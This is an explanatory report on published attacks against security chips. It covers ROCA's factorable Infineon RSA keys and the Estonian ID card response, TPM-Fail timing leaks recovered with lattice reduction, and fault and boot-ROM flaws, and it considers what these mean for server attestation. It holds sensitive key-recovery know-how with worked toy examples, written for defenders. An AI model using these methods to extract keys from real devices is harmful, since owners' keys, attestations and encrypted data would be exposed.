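# Physical and side-channel attacks that have broken security chips, and what they mean for server roots of trust

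## What does a security chip protect, and in what ways can it be broken?

A security chip is a small processor, or an isolated part of a larger one, that stores cryptographic keys and produces evidence about the computer it is in. Phones, laptops, bank cards and servers contain them. Much of the rest of a computer's security depends on this chip. Disk encryption needs a key that a thief cannot copy out of the machine, and a company renting a server in someone else's building needs evidence that the server runs the software the provider promised.

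Engineers call a component in this position a root of trust. The rest of the computer's security depends on it behaving correctly, with no means of checking that it does. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard behind the most common type of security chip, describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A buyer can find out who made the chip and which laboratory evaluated it, but not whether it is behaving correctly now.

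Between 2017 and 2021, researchers published breaks of security chips in products from Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Intel, Apple, Google and AMD. Their methods differed greatly, and how much a break should worry a server operator who expects attacks from a state depends largely on the method.

### Three jobs in a server

A root of trust checks firmware, the software that sits in a device's own permanent memory and runs before the operating system. When the server powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the silicon. In secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature of the next stage before running it. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Jacob, 2021) describes this sequence in the security core inside AMD processors. The boot ROM loads a public key from an ordinary memory chip on the motherboard and verifies it against a hash, a short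 fingerprint computed from the data. If the key passes, the boot ROM uses it to verify the core's main firmware, and further programs go through the same kind of check. Every later check depends on that first comparison, so an attacker who gets a false key past the boot ROM can sign the rest of the firmware.

A machine can also record what it runs instead of blocking it. The boot code hashes each piece of software before starting it and sends the hash to the security chip. The chip appends this hash to a register's current value, hashes the combination, and stores the result in the register. Software cannot restore the register to an earlier value, so malicious code that loads late cannot erase the record of its own loading. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

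The chip's second job is to hold keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which takes in data from outside software and returns a signature or a decrypted value. *TPM-FAIL*, by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, gives the example of a virtual private network server that can prove its identity to clients without ever having the private key in its own memory. The key should stay secret even if an attacker has full control of the operating system. Such an attacker can request signatures only until the owner cleans the machine, whereas an attacker who has copied the key still has it afterward.

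Attestation is the remaining job: the chip signs a statement about which firmware and software the machine is running, and someone elsewhere checks it. Two keys take part. The endorsement key is a long-lived key that identifies one particular chip, and the maker issues a certificate for it. The attestation key is the private key that signs the statements. In a TPM (Trusted Platform Module, the component that the Trusted Computing Group's standard describes), the process can run like this:

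1. The owner creates an attestation key inside the TPM and asks a certificate authority to certify it.
2. The authority encrypts a challenge that only the chip with the certified endorsement key can recover, and only if the new attestation key sits in that same chip.
3. When the right answer comes back, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.
4. Later a remote party, the verifier, asks for a report, and the TPM signs the contents of its measurement registers with the attestation key.
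5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with the values it accepts.

The separate attestation key exists mainly for privacy, since outsiders could link all of a machine's activity if it used its endorsement key everywhere. According to Buhren and Jacob, AMD's server processors have no separate attestation key and sign attestation reports with the endorsement key.

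The TPM standard guards against an attacker writing a false report outside the chip and having the chip sign it. An attestation key may sign only digests that the TPM computed itself. Genuine reports begin with a reserved header, and the TPM does not let the key sign outside data that begins with the same header. But the chip enforces these rules, so they don't apply to a copy of the key on an attacker's laptop. A verifier that receives a report signed with the copied key will find the signature and certificate valid.

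Attestation also depends on somebody acting on the result. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, the verifier grants or withholds privileges according to the result; a verifier that only writes reports to a log nobody reads adds no security.

### Separate chips and built-in cores

TPMs come in several forms. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, with its own processor and memory, that exchanges commands with the main processor over a slow connection. A firmware TPM is a program that provides the same functions on a security engine already in the machine. Intel's runs on the Management Engine, a coprocessor in its chipsets. AMD's runs on the AMD Secure Processor, formerly the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a separate security core inside the processor. On AMD's Epyc server line, that core also manages the keys that encrypt the memory of virtual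 machines. Cloud customers may instead use a virtual TPM, which is software controlled by the hypervisor, the program that divides one server among many tenants.

A secure element is a small chip, like those in bank cards and login tokens, that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. It usually plays no part in starting a computer. But Moghimi and colleagues count TPMs among the secure elements, and a discrete TPM is closely related to the chip in a bank card. This is one reason a break of a login token matters to people who run servers.

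What an attacker can reach depends on where the root of trust sits. Moghimi and colleagues regard the physical separation of a discrete TPM as an asset against an attacker who controls the main processor's software. But separation also leaves the wires to the TPM exposed, and researchers have eavesdropped on them. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre processors, drives and network cards. It puts the root of trust in the same silicon as the device it protects, because an attacker of reasonable skill can insert hardware on the wires to a separate chip and bypass its detection of altered firmware. Integration removes those wires, but the power supply stays on the motherboard, where anyone who has the machine on a bench can reach it.

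### The secret number behind each signature

Attestations are digital signatures, and many security chips can produce them with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. A single weakness in how a chip runs ECDSA can let an attacker recover the private key.

The chip holds a private key d, a whole number, and its owner publishes a public key computed from d. To sign a message, the chip takes h, a number derived from the message's hash. It picks a nonce k, a secret random number that it uses for this signature only, and computes from k a second number, r. The scheme rests on nobody being able to work back from r to k when the numbers have their full size, typically 256 bits. Finally the chip computes

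s = k⁻¹(h + d·r) mod n

and outputs the pair (r, s) as the signature. Here n is a fixed public number, "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by k.

An outsider who has the message and the signature knows n, h, r and s. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k. A second signature brings a second equation, but also a second nonce, so t signatures always give t equations in t + 1 unknowns. Collecting signatures gets an attacker nowhere without some further information. One known nonce is enough, however. Multiply both sides by k, subtract h, multiply by r⁻¹, and the private key stands alone:

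d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

As an example with small numbers, let n = 101, d = 37, k = 19, h = 5 and r = 8. (In a real signature, r is calculated from k.) The inverse k⁻¹ is 16, because 19 × 16 = 304, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. The chip computes h + d·r = 5 + 296 = 301, which leaves a remainder of 99. It then computes 16 × 99 = 1,584, which leaves a remainder of 69, so s = 69 and the signature (r, s) is (8, 69).

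Now suppose an attacker learns that k was 19. The product s·k is 69 × 19 = 1,311, which leaves a remainder of 99 when divided by 101. Subtracting h gives 94. The inverse r⁻¹ is 38, because 8 × 38 = 304 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 94 by 38 gives 3,572, which leaves 37, the private key. The attacker needed only one signature and one leaked number to recover the key, and can confirm it by computing the matching public key and comparing it with the published one.

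NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard, requires a new secret nonce, k, for every signature. It also requires that k be protected from disclosure and modification, and destroyed after use. Even with these protections, slight biases in how k is chosen may be enough for an attack, warns Pornin, who wrote an internet standard on the subject. Moghimi and colleagues recovered keys knowing only that certain nonces began with a run of zeros.

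Pornin's standard derives the nonce k from the message and the private key, so that a chip with a poor source of random numbers can still sign safely. This variant does not hide the computation. NIST cautions that side-channel and fault attacks may be a particular concern for hardware that signs this way. One reason is that the same message always produces the same nonce, so an attacker can repeat a measurement until the noise averages out.

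### Four kinds of failure

Some chips fail because they generate weak keys. In RSA, another widely used scheme for signatures and encryption, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can find those primes. In the ROCA flaw (2017), Infineon's chips chose primes with a special structure, so attackers could compute certain private keys from the public ones, however securely the chips stored them.

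A side channel leaks information about a secret through the way a computation runs, even when the key is sound and the result is correct. TPM-Fail (2019) used response times, and the attack on Google's Titan Security Key (2021) used electromagnetic emissions. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide to rating attacks on chips from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two ways of reading such signals. An attacker may start from a general assumption about how secret data affects the signal, or may first use a copy of the chip with known secrets to learn what signal each secret produces. ENISA adds that defences built for one signal may not cover another, so a chip protected against power measurements can still leak through the emissions from one small area of its surface.

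New algorithms will not prevent side-channel attacks by themselves. Version 1.85 of the TPM standard adds cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*. But a chip running that cryptography will still take time and draw current, and ENISA says side-channel attacks can in principle apply to any cryptographic algorithm.

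Fault injection means disturbing the chip so that it makes an error the attacker can use, for instance by briefly dropping its supply voltage, as in the attack on AMD's Secure Processor (2021). ENISA's catalogue of possible effects includes a skipped instruction, a value altered on its way from memory, and a test that gives the opposite result. If the test is a signature check, that last effect can be all an attacker needs. Buhren and Jacob stress that most faults are useless because the chip crashes or resets. The attacker therefore has to find the right moment and disturbance, and needs a way to recognise a failed attempt and start again. Faults can also reveal keys if the attacker compares a correct cryptographic result with a faulty one.

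The flaw in Apple's T2 chip (2020) is an ordinary programming mistake in the boot ROM. A manufacturer could fix such a mistake in most other code with an update, but boot ROM code is built into the silicon and can't be changed, so the flaw remains for the life of the chip.

Neither ROCA nor the T2 flaw is a physical attack in the strict sense. ROCA requires only arithmetic on the owner's public key, and the T2 attack sends unexpected data through a normal port without measuring or disturbing any circuit. This report covers them with the voltage and emission attacks because the same component fails and the consequences are the same. Either its signatures no longer prove anything, or the start-up process runs an attacker's code. Repair is similar too, since the owner may have to replace keys or hardware, and reinstalling the operating system changes neither. A state attacker, meaning an intelligence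 or military service with its own laboratories and ways to reach hardware through insiders or suppliers, has no reason to prefer physical measurements when the public key is enough.

### Access, and the cost of the second target

The least access an attacker can have is the public key alone. ROCA requires nothing more, and the owner cannot detect the attack because the attacker never contacts the chip. The attack can still take a lot of computing time.

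The next kind of access is through software on the machine or a connection over the network. Moghimi and colleagues tested three levels of this access: an administrator who can alter the operating system, an ordinary user, and a remote client who can only time the server's replies. Administrator access counts as a starting point for an attack, even though it already gives so much control, because a TPM is meant to keep its keys from an intruder who has that access.

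The T2 attack requires only a cable to the device. The attacker, or someone acting for them, must be at the machine but doesn't need to open it. An attacker who has the device in a laboratory can attach instruments to the circuit board, or open the chip's package, for hours or days. The Titan and AMD attacks, at least as published, both require this level of access. At this level, attacks that leave the package intact are very different from those that cut into it. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra includes the first kind and excludes any attack that requires removing the lid.

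Access describes a single attack on a single target, but a defender with ten thousand servers also needs to know how much effort it takes to repeat the attack on another. ENISA divides an attack's effort into "identification", which is creating the attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation", which is repeating it on another unit, possibly by a different person following written instructions. The general Common Criteria method for security evaluations combines the two. The smartcard industry wanted them separated because a published script can make a difficult attack easy to copy. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a slide deck from an industry body for secure chips, still separates them.

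ENISA gives harder attacks more points, and it gives more points for slow exploitation (repeating the attack) than for slow discovery. An attack scores 5 points for elapsed time if discovery takes more than a month, and 8 if each repetition takes that long. If discovery exposes a master key common to every unit, exploitation scores zero because no work remains.

The two phases can require different levels of access. The TPM-Fail researchers first studied their own machines, using keys they knew, to learn how timing related to the nonce. They then needed only the timings and signatures to attack a victim. An attacker with a good laboratory can likewise buy a server of the same model as the target, spend a year studying it, and do most of the difficult work before attacking the target itself.

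How long an attack can take and still be worthwhile depends on the key. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own key, in a system that blocks lost cards within days. An attack that takes a week is useless there. If the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile. A server's endorsement key fits neither case well, because it belongs to one chip but is long-lived, and copying it leaves nothing missing for the owner to notice and report.

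## How did Infineon's chips come to make RSA keys that can be factored from the public half?

Infineon's RSA keys were weak because its chips used a shortcut to find prime numbers. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found the flaw in January, told Infineon within days, and announced it in October 2017 in *ROCA* ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"). The flaw is listed as CVE-2017-15361 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

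The researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, had no access to Infineon's code. Švenda (2025), one of the discoverers, writes in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* that their group had been comparing more than 60 million RSA key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. The keys from Infineon's cards were visibly less random than they should have been.

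### A shortcut to prime numbers

To make an RSA key, a chip multiplies its two secret primes, p and q, to get N, and the public key consists of N and a small number e. The private key is a number d, chosen so that e·d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who knows p and q can compute d almost instantly, but someone who has only N must first factor it. Švenda estimates that factoring a properly random N of 2,048 bits, the usual size, would take about 6.4 quadrillion years on one processor core.

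Finding the primes is the slow part of making an RSA key. The usual method is to pick a random number of the right size, test whether it is prime, and try again if it isn't. Only about one in 700 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, and a smart card has a small processor. Chip makers therefore look for ways to avoid candidates that can't be prime, such as numbers divisible by 3, 5 or 7.

Infineon's shortcut was an algorithm called "Fast Prime". Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates its foundations to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later. Working only from the keys, the discoverers recovered its formula, which they published in full in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*:

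p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the first n primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for all keys of a given size. Only k and a are random. Because 65537 is prime and does not divide M, its powers share no factor with M, and adding a multiple of M does not change that. Every candidate the formula produces is therefore free of small prime factors, so the chip spends no time testing candidates that have them.

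The flaw is that the powers of a single number reach only some of the remainders that have this property. Take M = 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Of the numbers below 210, 48 have no factor in common with it, and a sound generator would use them all. But 65537 leaves remainder 17 when divided by 210, so the formula can use only the powers of 17. Multiplying by 17 again and again, and keeping the remainder each time, gives

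17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173, 1

and then 17 again. That is 12 remainders out of 48. The prime 227 (210 + 17) could come out of such a generator, but the prime 223 (210 + 13) never could.

Replacing 65537 with another number would not have solved this, because no number has more than 12 different powers modulo 210, as Bernstein and Lange (2017) point out in *Reconstructing ROCA*. They compare Fast Prime with a method that Joye and Paillier published in 2006. That method also multiplies repeatedly by a constant, but it starts from a fresh random number, so it can reach every remainder. Fast Prime seems to be an oversimplified version of it. Bernstein and Lange add that a choice like this could be a deliberate weakness with plausible deniability, but they offer no evidence that it was.

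### A fingerprint in the public key

The product of two powers of 17 is also a power of 17, so N has the same pattern. Suppose p = 227 and q = 257, which leave remainders 17 and 47 when divided by 210. Then N = 58,339, which leaves remainder 169, and 169 is on the list. Anyone can make this check using only N. With M as small as 210, the check proves little, because a random N that shares no factor with 210 would pass it one time in four.

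The real M is far larger. For 512-bit keys it is the product of the first 39 primes, up to 167, and for 2,048-bit keys the product of the first 126, up to 701. Nemec and colleagues calculate that a random 512-bit N would pass the test with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁴, which is effectively zero. Their test correctly classified all 3 million keys they tried from the flawed library and all 1 million from OpenSSL, a widely used software library. Each check takes microseconds on a laptop. Part of the pattern can even be checked by hand, since dividing an Infineon N by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas sound keys leave all ten possible remainders equally often.

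Owners can use the fingerprint to find their weak keys, and attackers can use it to search a large collection for keys worth the computing time to factor.

The formula also removes most of the randomness from the primes. A prime in a 512-bit key has 256 bits, but M accounts for 219 of them, which leaves 37 for k. The exponent a adds another 62, for a total of 99 random bits. By the same count, a 1,024-bit prime in a 2,048-bit key has about 309. Nobody can try 2⁹⁹ possibilities, let alone 2³⁰⁹, so the attack relies on the simple mathematical form of the primes as well as the lost randomness.

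### From part of a prime to the whole

In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed how to factor an RSA modulus N when half the bits of one of its primes, p, are known. The method also works when the known information is the remainder of p after division by a number with at least a quarter as many bits as N, which is 512 bits for a 2,048-bit key.

Suppose an attacker has guessed a correctly. The remainder r = 65537ᵃ mod M is then known, and in p = k·M + r the only unknown is k, which is small compared with p. In outline, the attacker finds k like this:

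1. Write the polynomial f(x) = M·x + r. At x = k its value is p, so p divides that value.
2. Collect more polynomials whose values at x = k are multiples of p. The constant N is one, since p divides N, and x·f(x) is another.
3. Add and subtract multiples of these polynomials to get a new one, g(x), with much smaller coefficients. Its value at k is still a multiple of p.
4. If the coefficients are small enough, g(k) lies between −p and p. The only multiple of p in that range is zero, so k solves the ordinary equation g(x) = 0, which standard software can handle.

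The attacker can do all of this without knowing p. Most of the computing goes into step 3, which uses lattice reduction to find the right combination. The full method works with powers of p in the same way. A larger M helps because it leaves a smaller k, which keeps g(k) small.

If the guess for a is wrong, the method yields no factor and the attacker tries the next one. With Infineon's M, a 2,048-bit key could take 2²⁵⁵ guesses, too many for Coppersmith's method alone to be practical.

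The attack is practical because M has 971 bits for a 2,048-bit key, far more than the 512 the attack needs. An attacker can drop some of the small primes from M, leaving a smaller product M′, and every Infineon prime still fits the formula with M′ in place of M. But 65537 has fewer different powers modulo M′, so there are fewer guesses to make. In the toy case, dropping 7 from 210 leaves 30, and the only powers of 17 modulo 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, which reduces the number of guesses from twelve to four.

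The number of guesses depends on which primes are dropped. Dropping 5 instead of 7 would leave six guesses. In real 512-bit keys, removing the prime 167 divides the number of guesses by 83 and shortens M by only about 7 bits. An M′ close to the minimum size means fewer guesses but makes each one much slower, so Nemec and colleagues searched for the divisor that gave the shortest total time for each key size. For 2,048-bit keys, where the minimum is 512 bits, they settled on an M′ of about 552 bits, with each guess taking roughly a fifth of a second. They also halved the work, because finding either p or q is enough.

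| Key size | Guesses with full M | Guesses with M′ | Longest time on one core | Highest cost on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2⁶¹ | 600,000 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 2¹³⁴ | 550 million | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 2²⁵⁵ | 21 billion | 141 years | $40,305 |

These are worst cases, and on average an attacker needs half as much. The work can be split among machines, so 1,000 cores would factor any vulnerable 2,048-bit key within about 51 days. Nemec and colleagues estimate that an attacker who owns the hardware and breaks many keys would spend at most $944 per key on electricity.

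Infineon used a different M for different ranges of key size, so a longer key is not always safer against this attack. A 1,280-bit key is harder to break this way than a 2,048-bit key, and a 3,072-bit key would take more than 10²⁵ years to factor. But the older TPM standard, version 1.2, supports only 2,048-bit RSA keys, so its users could not avoid the attack by choosing another length.

The 2,048-bit figure is partly an extrapolation. The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits, but for 2,048 bits they generated 137,000 keys on a card, exported the private halves, and picked the 24 that their search would reach soonest. Each of those took less than a week to factor. They estimated the time for an ordinary key by multiplying the measured time per guess by the known number of guesses, so a large error is unlikely.

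The discoverers held back their method for two weeks after the announcement so that people could replace their keys, but they released the fingerprint test. From that test and the few published details, Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part-time, they had an attack 5 to 25 percent faster than the original, and the discoverers confirmed that their code broke real Infineon keys.

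The speed-up changes the cost of the attack only slightly. It is more worrying that Bernstein and Lange worked out the attack so quickly, because the odd statistics of Infineon's keys had been in print since August 2016. Their best guess is that serious attackers found the flaw years earlier and had been using it quietly. Nobody has published evidence of this, though the attack would leave none on a victim's machine.

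### TPMs, cards and tokens

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) put the number at 1 billion chips or more in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The estimates differ so much partly because few owners of security chips publish their keys. Researchers could count weak keys only where public keys were easy to collect, and by the time of the announcement they had confirmed about 760,000.

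The share of weak keys varied widely across the places the researchers could check. About a quarter of the 41 laptop models they tested had a TPM that made weak keys. Among more than 100 million web certificates, they found only 15 weak keys, nearly all apparently connected with industrial control systems. They found none among the certificate authorities that web browsers trust. The affected chips had security certifications.

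The flaw affected the YubiKey 4, a login token, when its owner used it to generate an RSA key for email encryption or smart-card functions. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* estimates that about 2 percent of customers used those functions. Keys generated on a computer and copied to the token were safe because the flaw was in how the chip generated RSA keys.

In a TPM, the damage depends on which key an attacker factors. The storage root key encrypts the other keys that the TPM stores outside itself, so whoever factors it can decrypt them. Nemec and colleagues reasoned that a thief who factored this key could unlock a stolen laptop protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, even if the owner had set a PIN. They did not try this. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017), BitLocker is at risk only on machines with TPM version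 1.2.

An attacker who factors an attestation key can sign false reports. Factoring an endorsement key would be worse, because the attacker could then vouch for any number of new attestation keys made outside the chip. Nemec and colleagues considered that possibility, but Infineon says its endorsement keys were sound because it made them in the factory with a slower method. Microsoft's advice is consistent with that account. The company warned that its device health service could not trust a compromised machine's reports if it checked only the attestation key's certificate, and told customers to have the service check the endorsement key's certificate instead.

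### Repairing chips and replacing keys

Many smart cards store the flawed library in read-only memory, where no update can reach it. TPM firmware was easier to fix, and Infineon produced a corrected version that computer makers could distribute to machines already in use. For servers and PCs running Windows, Microsoft set out a repair in several stages:

1. Install the Windows update, which detects affected TPMs and lets Windows generate new keys in software for the time being.
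2. Find out which machines are affected.
3. Install the TPM firmware from the computer's manufacturer.
4. Make each service that relied on the TPM create new keys, and clear the old ones from the chip.

The order is important because if an administrator installs the firmware first, Windows can no longer detect that the machine was affected, and the weak keys may stay in use. Microsoft's checking script therefore compares the current firmware version with the one the TPM had when its owner last cleared it. If they differ, the script prompts the administrator to clear the chip even though its firmware is now safe.

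Clearing the TPM stops every service that uses its keys until someone sets that service up again. Under Microsoft's *BitLocker mitigation plan for vulnerability in TPM*, administrators suspend disk encryption before they clear the chip. Data that depends on a deleted key is lost unless there is another way to recover it.

Estonia had to do this for much of its population. About 800,000 identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, contained the flawed chips, and people used the cards to sign contracts and vote. The researchers told the government about the flaw on 30 August 2017. RIA later complained that the usual sources of warning, including the vendors, had failed.

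Officials at first argued that large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable, estimating that it would cost €80,000 to break one card and €60 billion to break them all. Bernstein and Lange replied that the real costs were thousands of times lower. Rented computers are a poor way to break keys in bulk, and breaking a tenth of the cards might be enough to swing an election, as Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported. Even by the discoverers' own estimate of electricity costs, breaking one key on each of 750,000 cards would cost about $350 million on average, a small fraction of €60 billion.

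Issuing new cards would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by the Estonian security company Cybernetica. The existing chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, whose key generation did not have the flaw, so Estonia switched algorithms instead of replacing the cards. Cardholders could install the update at home with a card reader or have the police install it. In 2024, researchers found a separate leak, EUCLEAK, in Infineon's library.

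The update came out on 25 October, and RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) describes technical problems that began as soon as large numbers of people tried to install it. On 3 November the authorities suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, 95 percent of those in electronic use. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports no known case of abuse.

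Other countries had fewer options. Spain deactivated the certificates on identity cards made since April 2015, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. The article cites a Spanish newspaper's estimate that the flaw could affect more than 17 million cards.

### Consequences for servers

A server operator cannot keep an attestation certificate secret, because verifiers need it to check the server's reports. The issuing authority and each verifier end up with copies, including in their logs and backups. An attacker who collects those copies can test each key in microseconds, then factor only the weak keys from machines that matter. Guards and locked racks don't prevent this, and an intelligence service could easily afford the $40,000 or less that each key costs to factor. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes a manufacturing fault, unrelated to ROCA, that put corrupted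 values of N into Estonian certificates and in one case allowed full recovery of the private key.

Buying from several computer makers gives less protection than it seems to, because an operator with a mixed fleet could have had the same weakness in every rack without knowing it. RIA lists Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu among the brands with affected TPMs, and all of those TPMs contained the same Infineon library. Infineon was one of the three largest makers of secure chips, and it gave the library to other developers only in compiled form, so those developers could not read the code that chose the primes.

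New firmware changes only how a chip makes future keys. If an attacker has already factored the old attestation key, verifiers will keep accepting signatures made with it until someone revokes its certificate, even after the server's TPM has deleted the key. Revocation doesn't protect secrets already encrypted with a weak key, because an attacker who recorded the encrypted data can still factor the key and read them.

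## How did response times reveal keys held inside TPMs?

TPM-Fail, published two years after ROCA, recovers sound keys rather than the weak ones that Infineon's chips had generated. The attacker requests ordinary ECDSA signatures from a TPM, measures how long each one takes, and can compute the private key after collecting enough of them. Moghimi and colleagues did this to Intel's firmware TPM and to a separate chip from STMicroelectronics (ST) that was certified as resistant to such attacks. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed another timing leak and an unrelated bug in the sample code that many manufacturers use to build TPMs.

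### Why some signatures took less time

The slow step in an ECDSA signature is computing r. The chip multiplies a fixed point on the curve by the nonce k, using a long series of doublings and additions that follow the binary digits of k. A 256-bit nonce that begins with four zeros is really a 252-bit number, just as 0042 is 42. A program that starts at the first nonzero digit has fewer steps, so it finishes sooner.

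Some nonces begin with zeros even when the chip's random numbers are good. Half of all nonces begin with at least one zero bit, one in 16 with at least four, and one in 256 with at least eight.

On the ST chip, each extra leading zero bit in the nonce shortened signing by about 200,000 ticks of the host processor's clock, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond, which suggests that its program handles one bit at a time. Signing times on Intel's firmware TPM instead fell into separate clusters, apparently because its program handled the nonce in groups of four bits and skipped leading groups that contained only zeros. Moghimi reports in *Remote Timing Attacks on TPMs, AKA TPM-Fail* that each skipped group saved 1.11 milliseconds. A whole signature took about 130 milliseconds.

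The researchers tested eight laptops and desktops. Five used Intel's firmware TPM, and the other three had separate chips from ST, Infineon and Nuvoton. Signing times on the Infineon chip varied, but they found no link to the nonce. Nuvoton's chip took the same time for every ECDSA signature. RSA signing times on the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs depended on the key, but seemed to reveal only a few bits of it, too few for an attack.

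The standard Linux driver can hide differences of a millisecond because it waits 20 milliseconds before checking again whether the TPM has finished, and doubles the wait each time. The researchers modified the driver to check continuously, which an intruder with administrator rights could also do. After studying the TPMs using keys they knew, they repeated the attack on keys that the Intel and ST TPMs had generated internally, and recovered those as well.

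### Finding the key from short nonces

Rearranging the signing equation gives the nonce in terms of the private key d. For signature number i,

kᵢ = sᵢ⁻¹·hᵢ + sᵢ⁻¹·rᵢ·d mod n

The attacker knows everything on the right except d. With aᵢ = sᵢ⁻¹·hᵢ and bᵢ = sᵢ⁻¹·rᵢ, the equation becomes kᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ·d mod n. The equation alone doesn't narrow down d, because every possible d produces some value of kᵢ. But a fast signature means that kᵢ is small, which rules out most values of d because they would make kᵢ large. Recovering d from a collection of such equations is called the hidden number problem, which Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan formulated in 1996.

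Take n = 101 and d = 37 again. Suppose the attacker has picked out three fast signatures, knows from their timing that each nonce is below 13, and has worked out these equations:

- k₁ = 93 + 14·d mod 101
- k₂ = 47 + 29·d mod 101
- k₃ = 38 + 40·d mod 101

Only 12 of the 100 possible keys put k₁ between 1 and 12. Of those 12, only 23, 30, 37 and 44 also make k₂ small enough, and of these, only 37 also makes k₃ small enough. The private key is therefore 37, and the nonces were 5, 9 and 3.

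Nobody can try every value of a 256-bit key, so the attacker uses lattice reduction, which also did most of the computing in ROCA. The three a's form one list, (93, 47, 38), and the three b's form another, (14, 29, 40). Multiplying the list of b's by 37 and adding the list of a's gives (611, 1,120, 1,518). Subtracting 101 from each entry as many times as possible leaves the list of nonces, (5, 9, 3). The attacker doesn't know the multiplier 37, but does know that some combination of these lists has only small entries, and that such combinations are rare.

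Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per signature. The possible combinations form a regular grid, called a lattice, and the list of nonces is a grid point unusually close to the origin. Lattice reduction starts from the known lists and repeatedly subtracts multiples of one from another to make them shorter. If the nonces are short enough and there are enough of them, one of the resulting lists is the list of nonces. Moghimi and colleagues gave every list two extra entries, one of which holds a scaled form of the private key, d, so finding the short list also revealed the key.

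### How many signatures an attacker needs

Knowing that a signature's nonce starts with four zero bits rules out 15 of every 16 candidate keys, which provides four bits of information. Recovering a 256-bit key therefore takes at least 64 such signatures. About 81 of 1,300 random signatures should have such a nonce, and together they provide about 325 bits, more than the 256 needed.

The paper's results agree with this estimate. The researchers needed 78 useful signatures to recover the key from Intel's TPM in 92 percent of attempts, and their table of results lists a total of 1,248 signatures, which is 78 × 16. Those 78 carry 312 bits. The surplus over 256 bits is necessary because lattice reduction can miss the right list when other lists are nearly as short.

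An attacker can also wait for shorter nonces. Each one carries more information, but they are so rare that the total rises steeply:

| Leading zeros | Share of nonces | Useful signatures needed | Bits they carry | Signatures to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 78 | 312 | 1,248 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 35 | 280 | about 9,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 23 | 276 | about 94,000 |

The last column is the number of useful signatures multiplied by their rarity. Four zeros are the best choice when the timings are clean, but eight may work better when they are noisy, because signatures that skip two groups of bits are easier to tell from the rest.

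### From administrator to network client

| Attacker | TPM and signature type | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Intel, ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel, ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Administrator | ST, ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel, ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client of a VPN server | Intel, ECDSA | 44,032 | about 5 hours |

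Collecting signatures took up most of the attack. Intel's TPM produced about 385 a minute, so collecting 1,248 took a little over three minutes, and lattice reduction took about one more. Moghimi and colleagues' abstract says this attack takes "less than two minutes", which is consistent with the computation time but too short to include collecting the signatures.

ECSchnorr, a related signature scheme, also uses a secret nonce. To attack it, the researchers timed the attestation command, which makes a TPM sign its measurement registers. An intruder could therefore collect the timings by requesting genuine reports about the machine.

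The ST chip needed far more signatures because its timings were harder to separate. Of 40,000 signatures, about 156 should have had nonces with eight or more leading zeros. The researchers used only the fastest 35, so a few bad measurements were unlikely to spoil the result.

An ordinary user can't modify the driver, so they have to work with noisier timings. The researchers collected 219,000 signatures this way and kept only the clearest cases, about one in 12 of those with four leading zeros. At that rate, they estimate an attacker would need the 15,042 signatures shown in the table.

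For the network attack, the researchers set up a server running strongSwan, an open-source VPN program, which used Intel's TPM to prove its identity to clients. A malicious client opened a connection, timed the server's signed reply, dropped the connection and began again. With the recovered key, the attacker could pose as the VPN server. An eavesdropper could not have recovered the key this way, because strongSwan encrypts the signatures it sends to clients.

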